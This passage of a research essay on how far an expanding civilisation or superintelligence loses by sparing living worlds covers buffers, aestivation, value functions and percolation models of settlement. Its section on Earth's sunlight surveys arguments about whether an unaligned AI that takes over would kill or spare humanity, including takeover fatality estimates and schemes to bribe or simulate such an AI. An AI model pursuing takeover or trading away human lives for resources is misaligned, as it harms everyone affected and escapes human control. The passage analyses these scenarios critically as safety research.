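| 5 years | 9 parts in 10 billion | 25% | 32 to 1 |
| 10 years | 2 parts in a billion | None | 1,024 to 1 |

A side with less industry can sometimes reach distant targets almost as early as a richer rival by launching later. Suppose both sides launch identical fleets on the same day, and the poorer side can reach 0.99c. With twice the energy, the richer side reaches about 0.997c and arrives at a target a billion light years away some 7 million years earlier. The poorer side would do better to wait a year for its energy to double, because it could then match its rival's speed and arrive only one year behind. If the richer side also kept growing, both sides would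 keep gaining by waiting until dust or heat limited their fleets to the same speed.

At that point the industrial lead has turned back into a delay of about a year. If the rivals come from the same star, the later one could still lose every galaxy in which the first to arrive secured all the stars. A lag in growth is therefore most dangerous while both sides are still at home, where the leader can take the remaining resources or stop the other from launching.

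### The long reflection

Ord proposed that humanity should first reduce existential risk and keep it low, then spend a long time working out what is worth doing, and only then do it. He called the middle phase the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* includes a passage in which the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, asks whether such a period should come before an irreversible decision like spreading to the stars.

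*Long reflection* cites three suggested lengths for such a period: Ord's "centuries (or more)", an estimate of perhaps tens of thousands of years, and the philosopher William MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million. If there is no rival, a 500-year delay would shrink the reachable volume by about one part in 10 million. *For A Deep Reflection* notes that Ord did not mean his proposal to be very exact, and defends the general idea on the grounds that mistakes could affect enormous numbers of conscious beings.

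A superintelligence might finish the thinking much sooner. If it reasoned a million times faster than people, it could do 10,000 years of thinking in about four days. Most of the delay would then come from explaining its conclusions and asking people whether they agreed.

Competition could rule out even a modest delay. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if AI speeds up technological change enough, there will by default be no time for extended deliberation. Suppose two neighbours are 10 light years apart. If one spends ten years reflecting while the other launches, the one that waits loses everything, but if both wait, they lose only about 2 parts in a billion of the reachable volume.

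A joint pause therefore loses very little, provided that everyone keeps to it. Sandberg's formula suggests that a pause would be easier to enforce before anyone can build probes that reach top speed. If someone broke it by launching at 0.99c, the others could in principle spend millions of years building a faster fleet and still reach a galaxy a billion light years away first. If the violator's probes travelled at γ = 29,000, the others would have only seven months to launch a faster fleet. They would also have to notice the launch, which could be difficult if the probes weighed only a few kilograms.

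Critics also question whether the reflection could come first. *Long reflection* reports the objection that removing almost all existential risk would require large, irreversible decisions, including some about space colonisation. Hanson rejected the proposal in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*. Stopping every launch for centuries might require a world government, which could be hard to remove and could leave civilisation stagnant. A superintelligence that already controlled all the launchers would not need to create such a government, but people would have to trust it to give up that control when the reflection ended.

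An expander that feared a rival could avoid choosing between speed and reflection by sending probes that claim territory and then wait for orders.

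## How much is given up when living worlds and other matter are left unused?

Probes that claim a galaxy and then wait for orders leave its matter unused for a while. An expander might also decide never to use some of it, because a planet has life on it, because that life may need room to spread, or because the expander's makers want part of the universe to stay wild. This could mean giving up anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the matter within reach. The amount depends much more on how much space the expander sets aside around each living world than on the worlds themselves.

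### The price of one living world

The table shows what an expander would give up in the solar system at different levels of restraint.

| What the expander leaves alone | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Enough power to keep 8 billion human bodies alive, at 100 watts each | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output |
| The sunlight that falls on Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
| Earth itself | 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the Sun's mass |
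| All the planets | 0.13% of the Sun's mass |
| The whole system | Everything |

An expander that spares only Earth and its sunlight can still take apart the other planets and collect the light that misses Earth, but it must leave the Sun intact unless it lights Earth some other way. Keeping the Sun shining leaves nearly all the solar system's matter unused for as long as it shines, because stars radiate so little of their mass. The blog post *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds most of the mass within four light years of Earth, and treats it as raw material for computers.

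If matter can be turned entirely into energy, a lamp as bright as the sunlight that reaches Earth could light the planet in place of the Sun, using about 3 parts in 100 trillion of the Sun's mass in a billion years. Life would be preserved, but this would still interfere with it, and the people living there might object. One reader of *On Eating the Sun* thought that most people would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies, and that humanity would dismantle the Sun only for some very bad reason, such as a fanatical dictatorship coming to power.

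A single star system hardly matters to an expander with 10²² stars in reach. The delay from working around it could matter more. The reachable universe shrinks by about 6 parts in 10¹⁸ every second, so a lone expander that gives up the entire solar system loses as much as it would by launching 17 microseconds late. Giving up Earth's mass is equivalent to a delay of 50 trillionths of a second.

### From planets to buffers

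An expander might protect more than the living planet or its star. A buffer of empty systems would keep industry out of the night sky and give a young species somewhere to go. Suppose the expander leaves alone everything within a distance b of each living world. If living worlds are scattered at random, the average number of them in a ball of radius b is qnV, where q is the fraction of stars with life, n is the number of stars per unit volume and V = (4/3)πb³ is the volume of the ball. A place is free to use only if the ball around it contains no living world, and for randomly scattered points the chance of that is exp(−qnV). The excluded share is therefore

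1 − exp(−qnV)

At Sandberg's local density of 0.004 stars per cubic light year, a ball with a radius of 100 light years contains about 17,000 stars. If one star in 10,000 has life, such a ball contains 1.7 living worlds on average, and the excluded share is 81%.

| Fraction of stars with life | Planet only | Whole system | 10-light-year buffer | 30-light-year buffer | 100-light-year buffer | 300-light-year buffer |
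|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10% | 81% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 15% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01% | 0.17% | 4.4% | 81% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0001% | 0.0017% | 0.045% | 1.7% | 36% |
| 1 in 100 million | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.000001% | 0.000017% | 0.00045% | 0.017% | 0.45% |

These figures come from elementary probability, not a published result. With one living world per 10,000 stars, protecting a 100-light-year buffer around each living planet instead of the planet alone multiplies the amount of matter left unused by almost 3 billion. A buffer's volume grows with the cube of its radius, so making it ten times wider has the same effect as making life a thousand times more common.

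The formula assumes that life arises independently at each star. If life spreads between neighbouring stars, living worlds will cluster, their buffers will overlap more, and the excluded share will be lower for the same q. The formula also assumes a uniform density of stars, but the same buffer would contain many more stars in the centre of a galaxy.

An expander could also choose the share it was willing to give up and size the buffers to match. If it surveyed the nearest stars and found life around one in 10,000, it could leave a buffer of 40 light years around each living world, containing about 1,000 stars, and keep the excluded share to 10%. If life were a hundred times more common, the same limit would allow buffers of less than 9 light years, with about ten stars in each.

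All these percentages apply to matter inside galaxies, which may be a small part of what an expander can use. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* estimates the mass that probes travelling at 0.99c could reach. Stars make up less than 1% of it, gas between the galaxies about 14%, and dark matter, the unidentified substance that holds galaxies together, about 85%. An expander that could use all of this could leave everything in galaxies except the dark matter untouched and give up only about 1% of the total. But gathering the thin gas between galaxies would take a very long time, and nobody knows whether dark matter has any use, so an expander in a hurry would need the stars and planets.

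### How common is life?

The fraction q combines the share of stars that have a suitable planet with the chance that life arises there and survives. Earth is the only planet known to have life, so much of the argument about that chance depends on how early life appeared here.

*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) compares the hypothesis that life starts quickly on planets like Earth with the hypothesis that it usually takes longer than such planets stay habitable. Fossil microbes from 3.7 billion years ago give odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a quick start. Carbon traces from 4.1 billion years ago raise the odds to 9 to 1, and a recent estimate that the common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago raises them to 13 to 1. Kipping adds that Earth-like conditions may be rare.

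*From Little Red Dots to Living Worlds* (2026) cites an estimate, with 95% confidence, that life arises on more than 13% of suitable planets if Earth is typical. *Beyond the Drake Equation* (2023), an inventory of habitable planets near the Sun, assumes that simple life eventually arises on every temperate rocky planet. If one star in ten had a suitable planet, a figure chosen only for illustration, then 13% would make q a little over 1%, and a buffer of 15 light years would put half of every galaxy off limits.

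But life's early start on Earth may be weak evidence about other planets. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) explains that if intelligent observers take billions of years to evolve, they will find themselves only on planets where life happened to begin early. Kipping's method allows for this effect, but the paper judges that his work reduces the uncertainty and doesn't remove it.

The uncertainty is hard to remove because we can't use the date of Earth's first life to distinguish a rare origin from a nearly impossible one, although the date is evidence against a slow origin. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) supposes that each habitable planet has a limited time T in which life can begin, at a constant rate λ, so the chance that it ever begins is 1 − exp(−λT). If λT is very small, the planets that do get life are about equally likely to get it at any point in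 the window. An early start on one of those planets is then only moderately lucky, and about equally so whether life arises on one planet in a thousand or one in 10²⁰. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, likewise concludes that life's early start does not rule out that it arose only once in the history of the universe.

The possible values of q thus run from perhaps a tenth down to one in 10²² or less. Someone who gave equal weight to each power of ten in that range would expect 100-light-year buffers to exclude about a sixth of all stars, 10-light-year buffers about 2.4%, and protection for living systems alone about 0.2%. The equal weighting is arbitrary, but it illustrates the risk of committing to a wide buffer before launch, which is that an expander would most likely lose almost no stars but might lose almost all of them.

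### Postponed use and lost use

An expander that leaves a living world alone could still use the system after life there dies out, provided no intelligent species inherits that world. Kipping puts the total lifespan of Earth's biosphere at 5 to 6 billion years, of which more than 4 billion have passed.

Waiting would destroy little of the matter. The main loss is starlight, which carries off about 0.07% of a Sun-like star's mass over its lifetime and can't be recovered. Cold matter such as rock and ice lasts far longer. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* suggests that the heavier elements stars produce may be more useful for computing than the original hydrogen. An expander that could get energy only from fusion would lose more, because the star would have burned much of its fuel.

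Cosmic expansion will eventually isolate clusters of galaxies from one another. After that, only settlers in the same cluster could use a protected region. An expander that wanted to keep that option would need to station settlers or machines nearby before the cluster is isolated.

It might want to wait much longer than a biosphere lasts. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* proposes the aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through a hot season. Advanced civilisations, it suggests, may have settled large regions early and then gone dormant until the universe is colder. The argument starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least

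E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can avoid most erasures, but they have to make some to correct errors. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin and will bottom out at around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. The same energy could then pay for far more erasures, which is where Sandberg's factor of 10³⁰ comes from. On these figures, the mass of the Earth, used then, would support more computation than burning the entire observable universe now.

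The paper describes a more realistic system running at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, where heat stops being the main source of errors. The universe will be that cold in about 270 billion years. By Landauer's formula, the gain would be a factor of about 300 million, still far more than an expander could get by outpacing its rivals. If the hypothesis is right, a patient civilisation loses almost nothing by protecting a living world for another billion years, because it wasn't going to touch that world's star system before then anyway.

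Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the factor of 10³⁰ rests on the mistaken assumption that a computer has to dump its waste heat into the background radiation. Erasing a bit uses up negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from complete disorder, and one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. For example, a civilisation with one hot body and one cold body can run an engine between them, use the work to erase bits, and put the disorder into the cold body, until the two reach the same temperature. No heat has to go into the background radiation, so its temperature doesn't matter.

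Today's universe is full of such differences, so Bennett and colleagues find no reason to wait until a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to a single temperature. At that point it would gain by waiting. A store at temperature T_R, with a background at temperature T, could pay for a number of erasures proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)

which keeps growing as the background cools. Even then, they argue, the civilisation could box in some of the background radiation while it was still warm and use the box as another store. They conclude that the cooling of space is an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including inert matter already at the same temperature as its surroundings.

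This reply weakens the case for sleeping much more than the case for sparing. Contrary to Sandberg's figures, an expander that uses its galaxies early need not waste most of their potential. A patient expander therefore couldn't make up for a large excluded share by waiting for a colder universe. But the reply doesn't imply that cold matter loses its value while it sits unused. The reply also suggests that a civilisation might preserve a few stars and supernovae as public art, using a small fraction of its total resources.

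### How much value the missing matter would have added

Losing 81% of the reachable matter could matter a great deal or very little, depending on how value grows with resources. For many goals, value rises steadily with the amount of matter. With half the matter, a paperclip maximiser makes half as many paperclips, and a utilitarian who counts happy lives gets half as many lives. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* assumes that more resources always produce more value, and allows that value might grow faster than resources. For other goals, value levels off. Someone who mainly wants humanity to flourish and learn might see little difference between ten million galaxies and ten billion.

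If value grows as Rᵃ, where R is the amount of resources, an expander that leaves a share x unused keeps (1 − x)ᵃ of the value it could have had. The table compares several cases, including a logarithmic one in which value is scaled so that one star is worth zero and all 10²² stars are worth the maximum.

| How value grows with resources | Value lost if 0.01% is off limits | Value lost if 81% is off limits |
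|---|---|---|
| As the square | 0.02% | 96% |
| In proportion | 0.01% | 81% |
| As the square root | 0.005% | 57% |
| As the logarithm | 0.0002% | 3.3% |
| Levels off at one galaxy | None | None |

If one star in 10,000 has life and the expander protects only those living systems, even the goals that depend most on the amount of resources lose little value. Leaving wide buffers around those systems is a substantial loss only for goals whose value keeps rising steeply with resources.

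An expander may not know which kind of goal it should have. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* notes that a civilisation unsure of its values may want to keep the option of acting on others, especially if it has to fix its plans before launch. Leaving a region intact preserves that option for the matter inside it. This guards against an irreversible mistake, and the expander gives up little if the matter will be almost as useful later.

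An estimate of what is given up also has to count the value of what survives. If a living world is valuable in itself, protecting it is partly a gain. If only the number of happy minds matters, that gain is usually smaller than the loss. By Bostrom's figures, computers powered by one star could run 10²⁵ human minds, so the sunlight that falls on Earth could run about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. For 8 billion people to be worth as much, each would have to count for more than 500,000 simulated minds. Anyone who thinks existing people have a claim to their home, or doubts that simulated minds have experiences, would reject the comparison.

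If wild animals suffer more than they enjoy, preserving a living world also preserves a great deal of misery. Many species produce far more young than can survive, and most of them die soon after birth, often painfully. If there is one living world per 10,000 stars, about 10¹⁸ are within reach. Sparing only the planets would require less than a ten-trillionth of all the starlight, so for a utilitarian who adds up happiness and suffering, happy lives elsewhere could easily outweigh that misery. Someone who thinks happiness in one place cannot make up for suffering in another would regard the misery as an enormous moral harm, even though the planets contain hardly any matter.

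A rule to protect life could take animal suffering into account. Earth had only microbes and other simple organisms for most of its history, and if that is typical, most living worlds have no animals that could suffer. On the others, an expander might reduce suffering without using the planet for anything else, for instance by treating diseases or limiting births. It would have to decide whether a world managed this way still counted as wild.

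### Proposals to keep space wild

Elvis and Milligan (2019) argue in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* that as long as the economy grows exponentially, humanity should use no more than an eighth of the solar system's exploitable material. The limit applies to planets, moons, asteroids and comets taken together, so people could use some objects heavily and spare others completely. It excludes the Sun, and might exclude Jupiter if its gravity makes mining there impractical. An eighth of the asteroid belt's iron would still be more than a million times Earth's currently estimated iron ore reserves.

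Elvis and Milligan chose an eighth as the limit because an eighth becomes the whole after three doublings. At 3.5% growth a year, the space economy would reach the limit in about 400 years, and humanity would then have 60 years to stop growing before it ran out of resources. They considered smaller fractions, which would give earlier warning, but thought that small errors in the growth rate would make the warning too unreliable. They also expect a limit to be much easier to agree on before anyone has a financial interest in breaking it.

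A superintelligence would get far less warning before it ran out of matter at home. If its industry doubled every year, it would go from using an eighth of the matter to using all of it in three years. Expansion between galaxies doesn't have this problem, because territory grows with the cube of distance. A frontier moving at constant speed has enclosed an eighth of its final volume when it is halfway to the edge, with more than 8 billion light years still to go. At that scale, a rule of using no more than an eighth would make sense only if wilderness was valuable for its own sake, and an expander whose value rises in proportion to resources would lose 87.5% of the possible value by following it.

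*Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (Likavčan, 2025) reviews several other proposals that do value wilderness for its own sake. Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck proposed "planetary parks" on Mars, modelled on national parks. Visitors could enter only on foot or by vehicle along set routes, or by landing in set areas. They would have to sterilise the outside of their suits and vehicles and leave no waste. Woodruff Sullivan went further and proposed a duty to avoid physical or biological harm to any planetary body, whether or not it has life.

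If an expanding civilisation followed Sullivan's rule and spared all planets and other solid bodies, it would give up very little matter, because these bodies contain only about a seven-hundredth as much mass as the stars. But probes land and build on solid bodies, so the civilisation would have to get its first materials from stars or gas, which is much harder. Parks would not cause this difficulty, since a probe could build on one asteroid and leave the rest of the system alone.

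Current rules deal mainly with contamination. NASA requires that a mission to an icy moon such as Europa have less than one chance in 10,000 of introducing organisms to a habitable environment. An expander that met this standard on visits to 10¹⁸ living worlds could still contaminate 100 trillion of them. It could avoid most of the risk by studying living worlds from a distance. Even a probe with no microbes aboard would be a danger, because the probe can copy itself.

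Likavčan doubts that untouched wilderness is the right model. He describes the solar system as a construction site that already includes Earth and its life, and treats conservation as one form of construction. He therefore prefers practical protocols to absolute bans. An expander that took this view would decide case by case how much to protect. This could let it use matter that a fixed buffer would leave untouched, but a young species would have no guarantee of protection.

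### Earth's sunlight and the question of who would pay for it

Even if an expanding superintelligence would give up little by leaving living worlds unused, it is disputed whether an unaligned one would do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, responds to people who think that AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. He compares a superintelligence to the businessman Bernard Arnault, who has about $170 billion. If a stranger asked Arnault for the same fraction of his wealth as Earth receives of the Sun's light, the request would be for $77.18, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. An AI that collected all the Sun's light would have slightly more for its own goals than one that left a gap for Earth, so it would need some reason to leave the gap.

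Yudkowsky argues that humans can't count on trade to secure their sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but this result assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't show that humans could produce more from Earth's sunlight than an AI could, and cars replaced horses once they could do the same work for less money. He also expects training to produce ambitious systems, because companies want AIs that keep trying when a problem is hard. If one AI were content with a little sunlight, its makers or competitors would build another that wanted more.

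*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that sparing Earth would take some work. Collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so a gap in the swarm would not stay in line with the planet by itself. The swarm would also give off infrared radiation, which could overheat Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. A rough calculation supports the overheating claim. If the swarm radiated in all directions nearly as much power as it collected, Earth would receive about as much power from the swarm's heat as from sunlight through the gap. This would double the power reaching Earth and warm it by roughly 50 degrees Celsius.

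Several replies accept the arithmetic but question the assumption that an AI would not care at all. Commenters on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times the sum in the example. Others answered that he chose the causes himself, and that an AI with many interests might choose something other than humanity. One commenter instead compared the situation to someone taking over your company, which earned $77 a year, making it worth billions, and hearing you ask for the $77 as a pension. That request is easier to grant than a stranger's, because humans would only be asking to keep what they already have.

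*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that even slight concern for humanity would be enough for AIs to let it survive. Humans would probably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took very little effort, and AIs trained on human writing might pick up a similar attitude. Humanity would survive but have almost none of the reachable galaxies. One reader called this balance fragile, because humans would die out if the AIs cared slightly less and would share real power if they cared slightly more.

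In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that working around living humans would slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. He guesses that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources as a result, which agrees with the rate at which galaxies move out of reach. He puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% if misaligned AIs take over, partly because he thinks they would probably have at least some motive to keep people alive.

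He also lists ways a small motive could fail: an impatient AI might mind even a month's delay, an AI might forget a very low priority by mistake, or several AIs might be racing one another and unable to agree on a pause. In such a race, an AI that waited a month would lose about 0.4% of all distant territory to an equally fast neighbour 10 light years away, more than 250 million times what it would lose with no rival.

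A commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that an AI that slightly preferred a universe with humans in it might still prefer a few extra galaxies, since even a billionth of the reachable galaxies is several whole galaxies. Similarly, the commenter said, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant that an AI would spend a small fixed share of its resources on humans, however rich it became. He thought this kind of caring was natural, since even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

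The disagreement is essentially about how value grows with resources. An AI whose only goal is fulfilled in proportion to the matter it uses will take Earth, however small a share of the total Earth is. An AI with several goals, some of which level off as resources grow, can satisfy a small one with almost none of its resources. Respect for those already living somewhere would also protect Earth, because it limits what the AI may do and so doesn't have to outweigh the value of galaxies. But one reader of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* warned that an AI with a trace of kindness might also have a trace of cruelty, which could make survival worse than death.

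An AI that cared nothing for humans might still spare them in return for a reward from someone else. It could meet aliens who cared about other species and would reward it for having kept one alive. More speculatively, a civilisation that had built an aligned AI could simulate unaligned ones and reward those that spared their makers, an idea that *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces to a 2007 message board post by Rolf Nelson. An unaligned AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might then decide that sparing humans was worth giving up a little sunlight. Soares has argued that this kind of decision-theoretic reasoning will not save humanity.

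Commenters on Greenblatt's notes suggested that some buyers who would pay an AI to preserve humanity might prefer a recorded copy in storage, or a pleasant zoo, to people living freely on Earth. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something humans would consider as bad as death. He estimated that storing people as data might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, while preserving the Earth might take up to a billionth. An AI paid only to keep humanity in existence would therefore have a reason to choose the recording.

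## Do protected regions slow the frontier?

An expander that spares living worlds ends up with less matter. It might also reach distant places later, depending mainly on how far its probes can fly between stops. If each colony can reach only the nearest few stars, every protected star is one fewer place from which to launch new probes. But protected stars barely slow the frontier if a probe can cross a whole galaxy in one flight, because it doesn't need to stop at them.

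### Stepping stones

Landis (1993), in *The Fermi paradox*, modelled the short-hop case to explain why no aliens seem to have visited Earth. He assumed that colonists can travel only a limited distance and that each new colony has a probability P of sending out its own colonists. This makes settlement a percolation problem, like water seeping through porous rock. If P is below a critical value, every expansion stops after a finite number of colonies, surrounded by colonies that never send out colonists. Above that value, settlement can continue forever and leaves only small empty pockets.

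The version Landis published in 1998 places star systems on a simple cubic lattice, so each has six neighbours. *Percolation thresholds on 3-dimensional lattices with 3 nearest neighbors* (2012) lists the critical value for this lattice as 0.3116. Landis set P to one third, just above that value.

A protected star has the same effect on the frontier as a colony that never launches. An expander on this lattice could therefore protect about 69% of star systems, chosen at random, and still spread indefinitely. If one star in ten had life and the expander spared all those systems, it would still have the other 90% to launch from.

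*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) argues that Landis's empty pockets would not last, because some colonies die out and reopen the way for those trapped behind them, and some that had no interest in expanding later change their minds. When Wiley added either effect to the simulation, settlement eventually reached every site. *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (Centauri Dreams, 2012) describes another simulation in which most large pockets also filled in, and the largest one left was about 30 light years across. Neither the death of colonies nor a change of mind among those that had stayed put would open a star that an expander had permanently protected, so Landis's original model suits this case better than the later ones.

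Longer hops lower the critical value much more. *Simple cubic random-site percolation thresholds for complex neighbourhoods* (2011) shows that it falls steadily as each site gets more neighbours. *Site percolation on square and simple cubic lattices with extended neighborhoods* (2020) puts it at 15% for a cubic lattice where settlers can also jump two steps in a straight line, giving each site 12 neighbours.

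Real stars are less evenly spaced than lattice points. Cartin (2014), in *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood*, used the positions of 5,481 star systems within 130 light years of the Sun. If each trip between systems can cover at most 6.5 light years, the group connected to the Sun contains only 91 systems. It grows to 2,111 at 9.8 light years and 5,138 at 13. The real groups are probably larger, because the catalogue misses many dim stars.

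Near the Sun, a single gap between stars can greatly limit expansion. When Cartin counted only single stars about as bright as the Sun's orange neighbours or brighter, a range of 13.7 light years connected the Sun to seven others, while a range of 14 light years connected it to about a thousand. A few protected stars could therefore shut in an expander with short-range probes, even if the galaxy as a whole had plenty of stars to stop at.

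Close to the threshold, the frontier also slows down, because the routes that remain wind around the gaps. At the threshold itself, according to *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015), the shortest route between two points grows faster than the straight-line distance. Bianco, Chibbaro and colleagues (2013), in *Reaction Spreading on Percolating Clusters*, simulated a reaction spreading across a square lattice with some sites blocked at random. For fast reactions, the front's speed as a fraction of its speed on an open lattice is roughly

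[(p − p_c)/(1 − p_c)]^0.16

where p is the share of open sites and p_c is the threshold, about 59% on this lattice. With 90% of sites open, the front keeps 96% of its speed. With 65% open it keeps 73%, and with 60% open about half. This lattice is flat, so the numbers are only a rough guide to what would happen in space.

Settlements that can die out are also fragile near the threshold. Shabani and Täuber (2026), in *Infection Spreading and Stochastic Extinction*, simulated epidemics on a flat lattice and found that fronts near the threshold move slowly and that small outbreaks often die by chance. A new front arriving from a neighbouring region could restart an outbreak that had died. Similarly, a settlement wave that failed among sparse stars might succeed later if a new wave arrived from a denser region.

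### Stars that move

Landis and Cartin both treat the stars as fixed, but Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) model moving stars in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*. Each run placed 10,000 usable systems in a box with random positions and velocities. Every settled system launched a probe at the unsettled system within range that it could reach soonest, then took some time to build another. Probe speeds ran from 0.001c to 0.1c.

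The model also allows for systems that nobody can or will settle. Planets may be unsuitable, and settlers may leave inhabited systems alone on ethical grounds. The density of stepping stones is

η = 2.3 × f × (d/10)³

where f is the share of systems that settlers can use and d is the probe's range in light years. This is the average number of usable systems in a cube whose sides are one probe range long. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues find that nearly all usable systems are connected once η passes 0.88. By that rule, an expander needs to use 38% of systems if its range is 10 light years, 5% at 20 light years, and only 0.04% at 100.

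Being connected is not enough for the front to move at full speed. The table applies the paper's formula for the front's speed to probes that fly at 0.01c, have a range of 10 light years and take 100 years to build. The cases in the table are not from the paper.

| Share of systems the expander can use | Front speed, as a share of probe speed | Time to cross the galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35.3% | 28 million years |
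| 99% | 34.6% | 29 million years |
| 90% | 28.4% | 35 million years |
| 50% | 8.2% | 120 million years |
| 38% | 4.9% | 210 million years |
| 10% | 3.3% | 300 million years |

At this range, sparing 1% of systems slows the front by about 2%, and sparing 10% slows it by about 20%. The front slows because colonies on its edge more often have no free system ahead of them and must wait for one to drift within range.

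Star motion also limits the slowdown in the last row. Stars near the Sun move relative to one another at about 30 kilometres per second, or 10 light years in 100,000 years. The fastest stars can spread settlement at about 100 kilometres per second. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues therefore put the time to cross the galaxy at no more than about 300 million years, no matter how short the probes' range or how few systems are usable. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that drifting stars would carry a civilisation's settlements through nearly the whole galaxy in about a billion years, even if it founded a new one only once every 100,000 years. Protection can thus slow a short-hop expansion by a factor of ten without stopping it.

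### Why buffers block less than scattered stars

If there is one living world per 10,000 stars and an expander leaves a 100-light-year buffer around each, it gives up 81% of the galaxy's stars. Probes with a range of 10 light years need 38% of stars to be available, so the remaining 19% would be too sparse for them if those stars were scattered at random.

But buffers remove stars in large clumps. The gaps between them still have the normal density of stars, so a front can move through almost normally as long as the gaps connect. For spheres placed at random and allowed to overlap, a standard result in percolation theory is that the gaps stay connected until the spheres cover about 97% of the volume. In this example, the buffers cover that much when they reach about 130 light years, which leaves the front almost no way through. At 100 light years, it could still advance along winding corridors.

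This makes it risky to fix the buffer size in advance. If an expander increased its buffers from 100 to 130 light years, the share of stars it gave up would rise by 16 percentage points, and it could also lose its route through the galaxy.

### Flying past

Short hops may be the wrong model for machines. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that percolation and diffusion describe colonists driven by population pressure, whereas self-replicating probes would explore deliberately. Wiley adds that if the settlers are computers, they can travel on the same ships that explore, so exploring and settling become one mission.

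A coasting probe uses no more energy on a long trip than on a short one, so it wouldn't save energy by stopping at the nearest star. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) estimates that launching a 10-kilogram probe at 0.01c takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, and that it would cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. Reliability is the better reason for short hops. Cartin uses a limited range to represent a constant risk of breakdown per light year, so the percolation results matter most for probes that rarely survive long trips.

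A probe that can fly long distances loses almost nothing by avoiding protected space. Suppose a region of radius b lies halfway along a trip of length L. Bending the path sideways by b turns each half into the long side of a right-angled triangle, and the extra distance is

2√[(L/2)² + b²] − L ≈ 2b²/L

Going around a region 10 light years in radius adds 0.002 light years to a trip of 100,000 light years, which delays a probe near light speed by about 18 hours. The detour is longer if the region is close to the launch site. If the region's centre is 50 light years from the launch site, the detour adds about one light year, but the region blocks only 1% of the directions a probe could take.

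If there is one living world per 10,000 stars, with a 10-light-year buffer around each, a straight line across the galaxy passes through about 13 protected regions. Going around each one separately adds about 0.3 light years in total, or three parts in a million.

These detours are necessary only if the expander forbids its probes to fly through protected space. A rule against landing and building there would add no travel time. A ban on passage could add a lot if the buffers are wide. At 100 light years, the buffers overlap so much that a long flight would have to follow the same winding corridors as a series of short hops.

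A protected star can even speed up slow probes, because they can use its gravity without taking any of its matter. In the simulations in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013), self-replicating probes explored fastest when they flew to the nearest star and gained speed from the gravity of each star they visited.

### Looking before landing

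An expander has to find life before it can spare it, but the search slows the frontier only if the probes wait for the results. If the expander surveys from home before launching, it loses as much territory as it would from any other delay of the same length.

The expander could instead launch first and keep looking. A probe travelling at 0.99c to a star 100,000 light years away arrives about 1,000 years after light that left at the same time. Astronomers at home could therefore keep observing for most of those 1,000 years after launch and still send the probe a better list of targets before it had to choose one.

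But the information would be old. When the probe arrived, about 200,000 years would have passed since the light used to choose its target left that star. For a galaxy a billion light years away, the gap would be about two billion years, even ignoring cosmic expansion. Life could arise in that time, so distant probes would have to check for it when they arrived.

A superintelligence could check systems for life before using them and lose little time. Each galaxy has billions of stars, and a probe could head for one where life is very unlikely, such as a massive star that burns out within a few million years. It could start building there and survey the rest of the galaxy as its industry grew. The search would delay the use of systems that might have life, but not the first arrival. The probe could build its telescopes after landing, so they would not add to its mass.

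Settlers who travel in short hops have less choice. Suppose probes fly 10 light years at 0.5c, then spend 40 years building before the next launch. Spending a year checking for life before building would lengthen each cycle from 60 years to 61 and slow the frontier by 1.6%. The settlers could avoid most of this delay by building on a comet while they examined the planets, but a rule protecting whole systems would forbid that.

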